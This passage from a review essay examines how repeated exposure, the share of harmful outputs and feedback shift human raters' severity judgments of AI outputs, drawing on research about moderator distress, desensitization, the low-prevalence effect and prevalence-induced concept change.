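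The work has probably changed since 2023. Pendse and colleagues suggest that as automated tools take over more testing, people may be left with the stranger and more disturbing cases. Seeing more intense material with less repetition might leave them less numb and more distressed than the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed.

### Distress and numbness in the same person

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, found a great deal of distress among experienced moderators, which suggests that repeated exposure does not simply numb people. They surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines with at least three months in the job. They also studied 45 workers in the United States, some of them moderators and the rest a comparison group of data labelers and technical support staff. In both samples, about 26% of moderators scored above the cut-off for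 probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 49% scored above the cut-off for probable depression. Clinical interviewers rated the American moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's (a difference of 1.5 standard deviations).

The comparison can't prove that moderation caused the symptoms, because nobody assigned people to jobs at random. Negative thoughts, avoidant coping and ongoing stress also predicted worse symptoms, and Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the amount of exposure alone does not determine the risk. The comparison group included data labelers who did not expect to see large amounts of graphic content, so the results are relevant to AI raters who regularly see such content, not to all data labelers.

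Estimates of how many moderators are distressed vary widely. Gauthier and colleagues cite a survey by Spence and colleagues in which 53% of moderators had a clinical level of distress, while Pendse and colleagues cite one by the same group in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. The surveys may have used different samples or cut-offs.

Distress and blunting can coexist, so a highly distressed moderator may still have become less alarmed by harmful content. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed felt both hardened and hypersensitive. Another worker could no longer watch programs or listen to podcasts that involved severe violence or crimes against children. The dual-process theory allows for this, since a reviewer could habituate to familiar outputs at work and become sensitized to other things. Emotions can also change in different directions. For example, anger at an abusive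 message may fade while dread of the next shift grows. PTSD can involve both strong reactions to reminders and detachment from other people, so a total symptom score does not show which of these a moderator has.

*HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that softens hate speech before moderators read it, lists both desensitization and sensitization as risks of the job but did not measure either directly. It cites earlier work in which experienced moderators reacted badly even to pleasant material meant to relieve their stress. A team therefore can't tell from its raters' well-being how alarmed they still are by harmful content. If raters report less distress in the second month of a project, the support they receive may be working, or they may have stopped reacting to what they read.

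### Experiments with hate speech

Drawing on surveys and an experiment, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski reported in 2018 that exposure to hate speech makes people less sensitive to it. The systematic review *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate* adds that this research suggests exposure makes prejudiced attitudes seem normal and increases bias against the targeted groups. A rater who changed in this way would feel less upset and would also have a different idea of what is acceptable.

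A team that included Soral and Bilewicz later looked for the change in the brain. In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand* (Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues, 2023), they put 30 young Poles in a brain scanner. Half read hateful online comments about Arab and Muslim migrants. The other half read comments on current affairs, which also ranged from mildly negative to offensive but did not attack a minority. Participants read the comments in four blocks, for about 14 minutes in total. After each block, they read short stories, some about a person in physical pain, and rated their empathy for the main character.

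In people who had read hateful comments, painful stories produced a weaker response than painless ones in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in taking another person's perspective. The group that read other comments showed no significant difference there. The pattern was the same whether the character was Polish or Arab, so if it reflects blunting, the blunting extended beyond the group the comments attacked. But the hateful comments did not significantly change activity in the regions more closely tied to sharing another person's pain. Average empathy ratings for characters in pain also did not differ significantly, at 3.23 out of 4 after hateful comments and 3.55 after the others. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in felt empathy. It also did not test reactions to further hate speech, and participants had read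 the comments to remember them rather than judge them.

Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, used a task much closer to safety rating, asking 2,622 Germans and Americans to act as moderators. Each person saw eight invented social media posts, rated how offensive and hateful they were, and chose what should happen to the post and its author. Participants rated the last seven posts as less offensive and hateful than the first, but were more willing to delete them. A safety team would have concluded that these people were becoming more lenient if it recorded only severity scores, or stricter if it recorded only deletions.

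Munzert and colleagues consider the lower ratings consistent with desensitization, but they did not measure emotions. The first post may have seemed extreme because people had nothing to compare it with. Although everyone saw the same number of posts, hatefulness ratings were also 2 to 3 points lower on a 100-point scale when the task's introduction mentioned either government regulation or free-speech campaigners than when it was neutral. The team suggests that a reminder of the public debate about hate speech made the posts seem less extreme.

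The evidence that emotionally blunted people miss harm is even weaker. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, cites studies in which bystanders who often encountered hateful content tended to become desensitized and to intervene less. But a bystander who does nothing may have recognized the hate and decided that replying was pointless. Testing whether reviewers miss harm would require items with agreed labels, and Munzert's participants gave opinions on posts that had no correct rating. The evidence that professional reviewers and red-teamers feel less consists of self-reports. The claim that they rate harm lower or miss more of it is inferred from those reports and from experiments on other people.

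### Early well-being surveys of AI raters

Two older projects at DeepMind asked raters almost the same question about their well-being and got very different answers. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had people label the toxicity of text written by a language model, then asked whether this task affected their well-being more negatively than similar tasks without negative language. In total, 62.3% said it did, with 30.2% answering "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more". The Sparrow team, which reported its results in 2022, asked both raters and red-teamers its version of the question.

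| Project and task | What the figure counts | Share reporting a worse effect |
|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues, labeling toxicity | Each annotator's most negative answer in repeated surveys | 62.3% |
| Sparrow, judging whether a dialogue broke a rule | 13 of 209 raters | 6.2% |
| Sparrow, trying to make the model break a rule | 12 of 533 completed surveys | 2.3% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the way the teams counted. Welbl and colleagues repeated their survey after roughly every 2 hours and 45 minutes of work and used each person's most negative answer. Someone who had one bad session therefore counted as negatively affected, however they felt in the others. Suppose a rater has a 6% chance of giving a negative answer in any one survey and completes ten surveys. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one negative answer is

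1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46, or 46%

One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller, but it could still be large.

The material differed too. Welbl and colleagues deliberately included extra text that an automatic classifier had scored as toxic, capping such text at 30% of the total. The Sparrow team mixed rules about harm with rules about other matters and limited how often people saw certain harms. In two pilots of its red-teaming task, 106 of the 120 people surveyed answered that they had seen no harmful language. The team suspected that mixing the rules and letting people skip tasks had protected participants, but it did not test this. Welbl's annotators were also contractors paid by the hour, while Sparrow's came from a crowdsourcing platform.

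In the Sparrow figures, red-teaming looks easier on people than rating, contrary to what the idea of interactional labor would suggest. But red-teamers could skip a sensitive rule before starting a conversation, while raters had to read a dialogue before deciding whether to skip it. Many of the red-teamers may never have obtained a harmful output. Still, some wrote that they felt bad about what they had typed and stressed that it did not reflect their beliefs. A short task for volunteers on a crowdsourcing platform is also weak evidence of how this work affects people who do it every week.

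Neither team asked about numbness. Welbl and colleagues surveyed annotators repeatedly but used only each person's worst answer, so their results don't show whether distress rose or fell as the hours went by. An annotator whose answers moved from "much more" to "the same", perhaps from getting used to the material, counts the same as one whose answers moved the other way, perhaps from growing more sensitive to it.

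### Coping strategies and their possible effect on ratings

Pendse and colleagues draw their advice from four occupations whose work resembles parts of red-teaming. Actors who play disturbing characters talk through the experience with others and use de-roling, which means doing things afterwards to remind themselves who they are apart from the character. Red-teamers could do the same and keep a separate computer profile or chat application for their adversarial work. Therapists protect themselves from compassion fatigue by remembering the wider purpose of their work and by seeing a variety of cases.

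Conflict photographers learn their own early signs of stress, like drinking more, crying easily, doubting the point of journalism or feeling sick. Some also use a small ritual before they look at traumatic images, such as imagining bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. Content moderators shrink images, turn off the sound and talk to colleagues. In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues had lower distress, but those who used mental health services did not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek help, so this doesn't show that the services failed.

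Pendse and colleagues chose these strategies to protect workers and report no tests of their effect on severity scores. De-roling and conversations with colleagues take place after a session, so they seem unlikely to weaken a red-teamer's reaction to an output while the red-teamer is judging it. Imagining a sheet of glass, however, is meant to reduce the reaction at the moment of viewing. This might lower scores from raters who judge severity by how upsetting an output feels, but Effron's experiment with reasoned judgments suggests it might not lower scores from those who work through written criteria.

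Pendse and colleagues also describe moderators who deliberately try to keep an emotional distance from content at work while strengthening their reactions to distressing events in everyday life. This might preserve their compassion for friends and strangers, but it would not restore their reaction to the next output in the queue, which is what a score based on feeling depends on.

Filters that make content easier to bear carry a more direct risk, because they can hide details that a reviewer needs. Zhang and colleagues interviewed one worker who needed a black-and-white filter to do the job and another who looked at images unfiltered to understand their context.

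## When repetition makes raters harsher

Repetition can also make people score an output more harshly. Suppose a chatbot keeps opening its replies to distressed users with the same cheerful phrase. By the thirtieth reply, the phrase may irritate the rater, who may also have begun to notice milder versions of it. The rater may also assume that something so common has already caused complaints and must be serious. Each of these effects could raise the severity score, even as the rater becomes less alarmed.

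There is less evidence for these effects than for the softening of moral judgments. The closest case involving AI-influenced text is a writing-style labeling project with two main annotators. The best experiments on notoriety found that it kept condemnation from falling, but they did not find that it made people harsher than they had been at first.

### Irritation with a recurring phrase

Growing irritation is a form of sensitization, which opposes habituation in the dual-process theory. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, looked for it while studying the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language processing. The phrase was about seven times as frequent in 2026 papers as in papers from 2019, when few researchers wrote with language models.

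Two of the researchers, listed as A1 and A2, labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers the uses came from. They saw each use with the sentences around it and marked it "annoying" if it annoyed them for any reason. Later they labeled 400 more uses, some from papers that GPT models had written. The table shows how often a use annoyed them.

| Set | A1, 2019 papers | A1, 2026 papers | A2, 2019 papers | A2, 2026 papers |
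|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 0 of 143 | 11.5% | 0 of 144 | 5.6% |
| Second batch | 4 of 100 | 11.6% | 0 of 99 | 10.0% |
| Later set | 0 of 40 | 17.9% | 0 of 40 | 5.0% |

A1 felt the phrase was becoming more annoying, but A1's rate for 2026 papers hardly changed between the first two batches and rose only in the later set. A2's rate nearly doubled from the first batch to the second, then fell by half.

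Labels on hidden repeats, items shown again without notice, showed no clear sign of growing irritation either. Each annotator saw 40 repeats per batch. A1 gave the same label to 76% of them and A2 to 84%, and most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while A2 changed two to "annoying" and none away. The repeats came from the same batch as the originals, so they could not be used to detect a shift between batches.

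The choice of baseline determines whether A1's rise or A2's fall looks significant when the later set is compared with the first 1,000 uses. Across both earlier batches, 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoyed A1 and 8.3% annoyed A2. Those batches included uses from the first and latest versions of revised papers, which annoyed both annotators somewhat less. Excluding them raises the starting rates to 13.1% and 10.1%, which makes A1's rise smaller and A2's fall larger. A simple comparison of proportions gives p-values of about 0.02 for A1's rise and 0.14 for A2's fall with the revised papers included, and about 0.14 and 0.04 without them.

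Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that A1 may be more prone to sensitization, and that the task itself may have become annoying by the later set. They also point out that the only 2019 uses that annoyed A1 in the first 1,000 came from the second batch. They leave open whether annoyance grows with exposure.

The rate didn't climb steadily during a session, though it should have if each new use added to the irritation. It was flat within both of A2's batches. A1's rate in successive fifths of the first 1,000 items was 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8%. In a third set, which only A1 has labeled so far, it was about 17% in the first half and 18% in the second. A use also didn't annoy either annotator more often when another "rather than" appeared in the text shown with it. The rate changed more between sessions, but the annotators' moods, their outside reading and the mix of items could all have changed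 then too.

The project has other limits as a guide to safety ratings. A1 and A2 both expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, and the researchers had no comparison group that labeled the later items without seeing the earlier ones. A1 and A2 were also rating annoyance itself, whereas irritation affects a harm rating only if the rater lets it. That seems more likely with a preachy refusal or a flattering reply than with instructions for making a poison, since style is a large part of what makes the first two bad.

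A harsher score after many exposures can be valid. In two collections of human preference data that Zamaraeva and colleagues analyzed, the odds that people chose a response were 37% and 24% higher when it contained "rather than", with length held constant. The team conjectures that such a contrast seems careful in a single response but becomes tiresome across a whole text. Only about one use in ten annoyed A1 or A2, yet the team estimates that about half of the 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy each of them. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day also sees its habits many times. For flaws of this kind, an experienced rater may represent regular users better than a new one, so a safety team has to decide whose reaction it wants to measure.

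### A sharper eye for a pattern

A1 also reported starting to notice types of "rather than" that had not stood out at first, such as contrasts between abstract near-opposites. Zamaraeva and colleagues connect this to perceptual learning, in which practice draws attention to the features that distinguish things. They add that once someone has noticed a pattern, it can seem more frequent than it is.

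The labels may show some sign of such learning. In the second batch, 41% of the 2026 uses that annoyed A1 were in sentences with "we" as the main subject, compared with 13% of the uses A1 considered legitimate. In the first batch the figures were 17% and 12%, a difference that could easily be chance. The team had analyzed the first batch before A1 labeled the second, and that analysis might have taught A1 what to look for. However, the researchers found this pattern by searching about 640 grammatical features, and a search of that size can turn up accidental differences between batches. The link with "we" reappeared in the later set, which makes an accident less likely.

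The annoying uses also tended to praise the option the writer preferred and disparage the one the writer rejected, and this tendency was stable across the two batches. An AI model rated how favorably each passage presented the two options, on a scale from −2 to 2. For uses that annoyed A1, the average gap between the options was 2.31 points in the first batch and 2.33 in the second. For legitimate uses, it was 0.78 and 0.83. A1 may have picked up a new cue but did not come to dislike loaded comparisons more.

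For a safety team, it matters whether a newly noticed pattern is a reliable sign of harm. Suppose a rater catches 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, then notices that dangerous instructions often come wrapped in a short story and starts to catch 85%. False alarms might stay at 10% if the rater has learned to recognize the instructions inside the story, or rise to 22% if the rater has merely become suspicious of stories. The last column again assumes 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful.

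| State of the rater | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Outputs called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before noticing the pattern | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 160 |
| Recognizes the instructions | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 | 175 |
| Suspects every story | 85% | 22% | 1.81 | −0.13 | 283 |

Both changes make the rater harsher, but only the rater who recognizes the instructions gets better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. The labels of A1 and A2 can't show which change took place, because no use of "rather than" is objectively annoying.

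Another part of the project shows how an unreliable cue can mislead readers. Two researchers who never judged annoyance in the main sets guessed whether short passages came from a person or a language model. In passages from 2019 papers, all written by people, one researcher leaned towards a language model for 41% of those containing "rather than" and 21% of those without any such contrast. The other did so for 24% and 11%. Neither could tell GPT papers from 2019 papers better than chance. The study did not test whether repeated exposure had taught them to suspect the phrase. A rater who has seen one phrase in many harmful outputs could similarly misjudge harmless outputs that contain it.

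### Notoriety

People may also take frequent exposure to something as a sign that others already condemn it. In *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, Brady and Effron proposed that hearing about a wrongdoing from several sources increases condemnation by making the act seem infamous, but also reduces it by dulling people's emotional response. To test this, they ran five preregistered experiments in which 3,939 people judged corporate wrongdoings that they had or had not already seen reported by several news outlets or individuals.

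In three of the experiments, including the two with news outlets and social media users described earlier, repetition made judgments milder overall. Brady and Effron then designed an experiment to strengthen the impression of infamy by telling participants that each wrongdoing they had seen repeatedly had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled people's emotions, but it no longer reduced their condemnation.

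Fading anger seems to have lowered the ratings of repeated stories about as much as apparent notoriety raised them. So the experiment supports the idea that notoriety raises ratings, but it does not show that repetition makes raters harsher on balance. The participants also read an explicit figure, whereas a rater who merely sees the same output several times has much weaker grounds for thinking that the public condemns it.

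Weaker hints of notoriety had less effect. Brady and Effron compared their new experiments with two of Effron's earlier ones, which used the same wrongdoings but did not say who had shared the news. Repetition lowered condemnation by 3.11 points in the earlier experiments and by less in the new ones, as they had predicted. The difference was barely significant, and the earlier participants had also known in advance that the news was fake.

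Safety teams can unintentionally signal to raters that a failure is well known. A rating screen might show how many users have reported an output, or colleagues might discuss a failure until everyone knows about it. Many reports are a good reason to fix a problem first, but they don't make any single output more dangerous. If raters see the count while scoring severity, their scores may partly reflect how well known the failure is.

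### What decides the direction

Experiments with unpleasant pictures give little support to the idea that the most disturbing outputs sensitize raters, even though habituation to very intense stimuli can be slow or absent. In *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025) showed pictures ten times each, for five seconds, and asked people after every showing how the picture made them feel. In the first experiment, 104 people, mostly students, saw the pictures they had rated most negative and most positive. Reactions to the negative pictures started at about 25 on a 30-point intensity scale and fell by an estimated 0.45 points per showing, or about 4 points in all. In a second experiment, more than 200 people all saw the same pictures, and the estimated fall was 0.25 points per showing.

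Reactions to positive pictures faded faster in both experiments, so negative feelings seem more persistent. But even the most anxious participants' reactions to negative pictures weakened about as fast as everyone else's. The experiments don't rule out sensitization in professional raters. Reactions that start at 25 out of 30 can't rise far, and the researchers excluded people who reported ever being diagnosed with PTSD, which some content moderators probably have. Ten showings in a row are also unlike months of work.

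Experiments with longer runs of pictures suggest that strong reactions can persist without growing. *A case‐by‐case analysis of EPN and LPP components within a “one‐picture‐per‐emotion‐category” protocol* reviews experiments that recorded the brain's extra response to emotional pictures compared with neutral ones. In one, people saw each of 40 pictures 90 times, and an early part of this extra response was about as large at the end as at the start. In several others, a later part shrank but did not disappear. These experiments measured how the brain processes a picture, and a rater's brain could keep responding this way while the rater's scores changed.

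Raters may react more strongly to a new kind of material than to more of what they have already seen. According to *Chronic Unpredictable Mild Stress Model of Depression*, a review of research on stress in laboratory animals, the hormonal response to a repeated stressor falls, while the response to a new one can rise above normal. Rats exposed to chronic cold, for example, released more stress hormones when experimenters restrained them. By analogy, a rater who has grown used to insults might react unusually strongly to a first description of torture, though hormone levels in rats are weak evidence about how raters score severity.

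Whether a flaw stands out from its surroundings could also matter. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, showed people some items nine times and others three times, once or never. People liked the frequent items more, but also judged them more extremely and found them more emotionally intense. In a later experiment, these effects depended on how often an item appeared relative to the others, and the absolute number of showings made no significant difference. For something unpleasant, the theory predicts two opposing effects, with greater liking making judgments more favorable and greater extremity making them less favorable.

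If this holds for AI outputs, a recurring flaw might grow more objectionable in a varied queue, where it stands out, but not in a queue where every output has it. Yartsev and colleagues showed each picture in an unbroken block, which may be one reason they found only weakening. But the moral repetition experiments mixed familiar headlines with new ones, so salience should have made the familiar ones seem worse. Pillai and colleagues considered both salience and notoriety as reasons repetition might make judgments harsher, but their text-message study found milder judgments. Salience therefore seems too weak to outweigh fading anger in moral judgments, though it might still matter for flaws that never caused much anger, such as an annoying phrase.

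People also differ in what bothers them. Of the first 1,000 uses of "rather than", 91 annoyed A1 and 66 annoyed A2, but only 19 annoyed both. Another researcher, who labeled 51 of the same items, was annoyed by 12 of 16 uses from 2019 papers and 17 of 26 from a random sample of 2026 papers. These differences between people are far larger than any drift A1 or A2 showed.

The project had only two annotators, so it can't show which traits make a person grow harsher or more lenient. Anxiety, an obvious candidate, did not change how quickly reactions to negative pictures faded. On the fairer comparison, A1's rate for 2026 papers rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, while A2's fell from 10.1% to 5.0%. Their average went from 11.6% to 11.5%, so a manager who tracked only the average would have missed both changes.

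## How the share of harmful outputs moves the line raters draw

A rater's standard can also shift when the mix of outputs changes. Suppose one in five replies from an early version of a chatbot is harmful, and only one in fifty from a later version. A rater who now reads mostly harmless replies may start to flag slightly careless ones that would have passed before, so the ratings understate the model's improvement. Or the rater may stop expecting harmful replies and miss a dangerous one.

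Psychologists have shifted people's judgments in two ways in the laboratory by varying prevalence, the share of targets among the items people see. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen their idea of what counts as a target as targets become rare. In the low-prevalence effect, they miss more of the rare targets. The experiments used colored dots, luggage X-rays, medical images and short research proposals rather than AI outputs, so they show which way a safety rater's threshold might move but not how far.

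### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first of seven experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for the other that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had hardly changed.

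The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared among 39 students even though the experimenters had told the relevant group that blue dots would become less common. In another experiment, with 91 students, the experimenters asked some to judge the same dot the same way throughout. They gave others the same request and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. The effect's coefficient was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the request alone and 15.3 with the request and the bonus. Adding the bonus therefore seems to have reduced the effect by about 30% compared with no instruction. A larger or more certain reward might have reduced it further.

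A sudden drop in blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue. Similarly, raters could call fewer borderline outputs harmful if a safety team moved them from ordinary conversations to a set of red-team attacks, where many more outputs are harmful.

Levari and colleagues found the same widening with threatening faces, and then with written material. In the last experiment, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The team had used scores from online raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous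 ones.

This task is similar to safety rating because the students read short texts and gave a yes-or-no verdict on each. But they had no written policy to apply and finished in a single session.

Levari and colleagues suggest that people judge each item by comparing it with others they have seen, so a doubtful proposal looks worse among innocent ones. Recovery from habituation could produce a similar change in safety ratings, because a rater who sees shocking outputs less often has more time to recover their sensitivity between them. But recovery can't fully explain the effect, which also appears when people judge whether dots are blue, a task that causes no alarm.

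### Why people miss rare targets

Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, suggests the opposite. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, simulated baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a phone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

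Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many of these misses are slips, in which people who have got used to pressing the "no target" key quickly press it even though they have seen the target. If that were the main cause, an undo button would largely solve the problem. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) write in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that slips have not proved a good general explanation.

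The better-supported explanation is that people raise their threshold for saying a target is present when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The threshold, measured by the criterion c, was about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when about half the displays contained one. Sensitivity, d′, did not differ reliably. The true shift in c may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and the team lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

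People searching for rare targets also give up sooner. A leading model described by Caruso and colleagues therefore has two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to call something a target and one for how long they keep looking. Both could matter when a long chatbot answer has one dangerous sentence near the end. A rater who expects no harm may stop reading before that sentence, or may read it, be unsure about it and rate it harmless. With a two-line insult there is little to search, so only the first threshold should matter.

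### How feedback changes the direction

Lyu and colleagues showed that the same person's line can shift either way, depending on whether they get feedback on their answers. Their analysis covered 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In each part, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. With feedback, c rose and people called fewer dots blue, while without it c fell and they called more dots blue. d′ stayed about the same in both cases.

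The proposed explanation is that people try to correct a bias they think they have noticed in their own judgments. Suppose a rater correctly judges 90% of harmful outputs and 90% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the rater flags 500 as harmful, with 50 misses and 50 false alarms. If only 100 are harmful, the same rater flags 180, with 10 misses and 90 false alarms. With feedback, the rater would learn that nine in ten of their errors are now false alarms, which is a reason to flag less. Without feedback, the rater sees only that they are flagging far fewer outputs, so they may suspect they have grown too lenient and start to flag more.

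In a second experiment, 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones in two parts, one with feedback and one without, and the order of the parts also mattered. People who began without feedback showed concept change when the rounded shapes became rare, but those who began with feedback did not show it later, apparently because they kept the high threshold they had just learned.

Feedback is probably not the only difference between the two lines of research. In the search experiments, Caruso and colleagues found that c rose more with feedback after every trial than with no feedback. However, recent search experiments without feedback have generally found little change in c rather than a reliable fall. Feedback summaries given only after each block made no clear difference, but all the evidence on them came from a single publication.

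Safety raters often work without an answer key, which would favor concept change. However, some projects give raters feedback during training or on occasional test items, which could push their judgments the other way. Two teams rating the same improved model could therefore move the line for what counts as harmful in opposite directions if only one team gives its raters feedback.

### Where concept change fails to appear

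Concept change seems less dependable than the low-prevalence effect, especially with realistic material. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal white blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal, though the professionals raised it less. Among people who began without feedback, the threshold (c) fell from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals. Neither fall was statistically significant, but these groups had only 13 and 9 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

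Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a similar result in a much larger experiment, which collected judgments of skin lesions from 803 users of a medical labeling app. Without feedback, average c was 0.34 when half the lesions were cancerous and 0.31 when a fifth were, again not a significant difference. This may be partly because the share of cancerous lesions fell only to 20%, compared with a fall to 6% in the original experiments.

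Results from face-matching studies are mixed. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe review three studies in which people judged, without feedback, whether two photographs showed the same person. When the rarer answer became less common, one study found a lower threshold, one found a small effect in the same direction, and one found no significant change. Lyu and colleagues suggest that concept change is strongest when a category has no clear standard, as with "blue" or "unethical". If so, raters should broaden their definition of a "manipulative" reply more readily than their definition of a reply that reveals someone's home address.

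In a study by Devine and colleagues, women became more likely to judge in-between bodies overweight when thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, which reruns psychology experiments, published a replication with 201 women that found no significant effect, but this is weak evidence against the original finding. Both experiments put the most ambiguous bodies in the half of the range that became rare. If the program drew evenly from that half, each woman in the relevant group saw only four or five of those bodies in her last 450 trials. The original study had 419 participants, so it had a better chance of detecting a change.

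Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a standard AI model for learning from sequences showed the opposite effect, assigning more of the ambiguous items to the category that had become common. Learning how frequent each category is may therefore not be enough to produce concept change. The paper also cites findings that concept change depends on social context.

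People's beliefs about prevalence also matter. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe studies in which people who knew that targets were rare raised their threshold even without feedback. This seems to conflict with Levari's experiment, where a warning did not prevent concept change, but that warning gave no figure and the students had no agreed boundary for "blue". Telling raters that "about 2% of these replies are harmful" might make them miss more harmful replies, whereas a vague announcement that the model has improved might not.

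### Retraining with blocks rich in targets

Since rare targets raise the threshold, a short run of frequent targets might lower it again. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had security officers search X-rays of five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again. Caruso and colleagues explain that the officers got feedback only during the fourth set, so they seem to have based their expectations on it.

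The study of skin lesions gives some idea of how long this effect lasts. Participants completed blocks of 80 images, sometimes minutes apart and sometimes days apart. After a block with feedback, they used a lower threshold in the next block if half the lesions had been cancerous and a higher one if only a fifth had been. Blocks without feedback had little or no influence on the next one.

These shifts were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. They were as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and Wolfe found no sign that they faded as the time between blocks increased. But 80 images is a short task, so the result does not show that one retraining block would keep a rater's threshold steady for a whole day.

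A target-rich block makes raters more willing to say "harmful", but there is little evidence that it makes them better at recognizing harm. In the skin study, the preceding block had little or no effect on d′, the measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets. A safety team should therefore expect more false alarms along with more hits. If the harmful outputs in the block are all blatant threats, raters may learn to expect harm without learning anything about the subtle failures that a better model still produces. Each block also exposes raters to more disturbing material, which could desensitize or distress them.

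The evidence is less encouraging for mixing a few known targets into ordinary work than for grouping them in a block. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Feedback alone can make matters worse when targets are rare. In *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of photo ID checks, feedback shifted people's criterion when mismatched photos were rare, and the paper advises against using it to reduce missed mismatches.

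### The influence of the preceding output

The previous item can also affect an output's rating. In a contrast effect, the rating moves away from the previous one, so a rude reply seems mild after a death threat. In assimilation, the rating moves towards the previous one, so the same reply seems worse after the threat. Levari and colleagues cite research on contrast in judgments of how serious crimes are. Wolfe mentions studies of serial dependence, including one with radiologists. In serial dependence, one judgment influences the next, usually through assimilation.

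Shuffling the outputs spreads this influence evenly, but it doesn't keep average scores comparable when the share of harmful outputs changes. Suppose a borderline output loses 5 points on a 100-point severity scale when it comes straight after a plainly harmful one. In a shuffled queue with 20% harmful outputs, a fifth of borderline outputs follow a harmful one, so the average score for all borderline outputs drops by 1 point. With 2% harmful outputs, it drops by 0.1 points. Going from 20% to 2% would therefore raise the average by 0.9 points, although the borderline outputs are the same. If assimilation added 5 points instead, the average would fall by 0.9 points.

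Contrast could contribute to concept change, while assimilation would counteract it. The prevalence experiments do not separate the effect of the last item from the effect of the last hundred. Trial order alone can't explain the shift, because Lyu and colleagues reversed it by adding feedback to the same kind of sequence.

### An AI answer beside its harmful original

In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) studied whether seeing a harmful AI answer changes how people rate a safer version of it. They tested a small model that rewrites another model's answers to remove insults, bias and other harms. The 57 participants all worked for the same multinational company, and only six had annotation experience. Participants first rated six rewritten answers for fairness or relevance without seeing the originals, then rated the same answers again with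 the harmful original beside each one.

Participants gave the rewritten answers lower scores the second time (p < 0.001), whereas a simple contrast effect would have made those answers look better next to the harmful ones. The drop was probably small, since scores stayed mostly stable overall. Participants still preferred the rewritten answer to the original in 67% of comparisons, and in 88% of those about fairness.

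Candello and colleagues suggest that seeing the original answers made people more critical of the rewritten ones. In interviews with 17 participants, some said the comparison exposed generic edits or changes of meaning. For example, a rewritten answer to whether Harvard or Stanford is more prestigious could be safe but fail to address the question. Assimilation is another possibility, since the harm in the original might have made the rewrite seem more harmful too.

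Everyone rated the answers blind first, and nobody rated them a second time without the originals, so people might have been harsher on a second reading anyway, whether from boredom or because they noticed more grammatical mistakes. The ratings covered fairness and relevance, and ratings of harm severity might change differently. Still, a team that shows raters the original for one version of a model and hides it for the next can't be sure that a change in scores comes from the model.

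### The reported harm rate at 20% and at 2%

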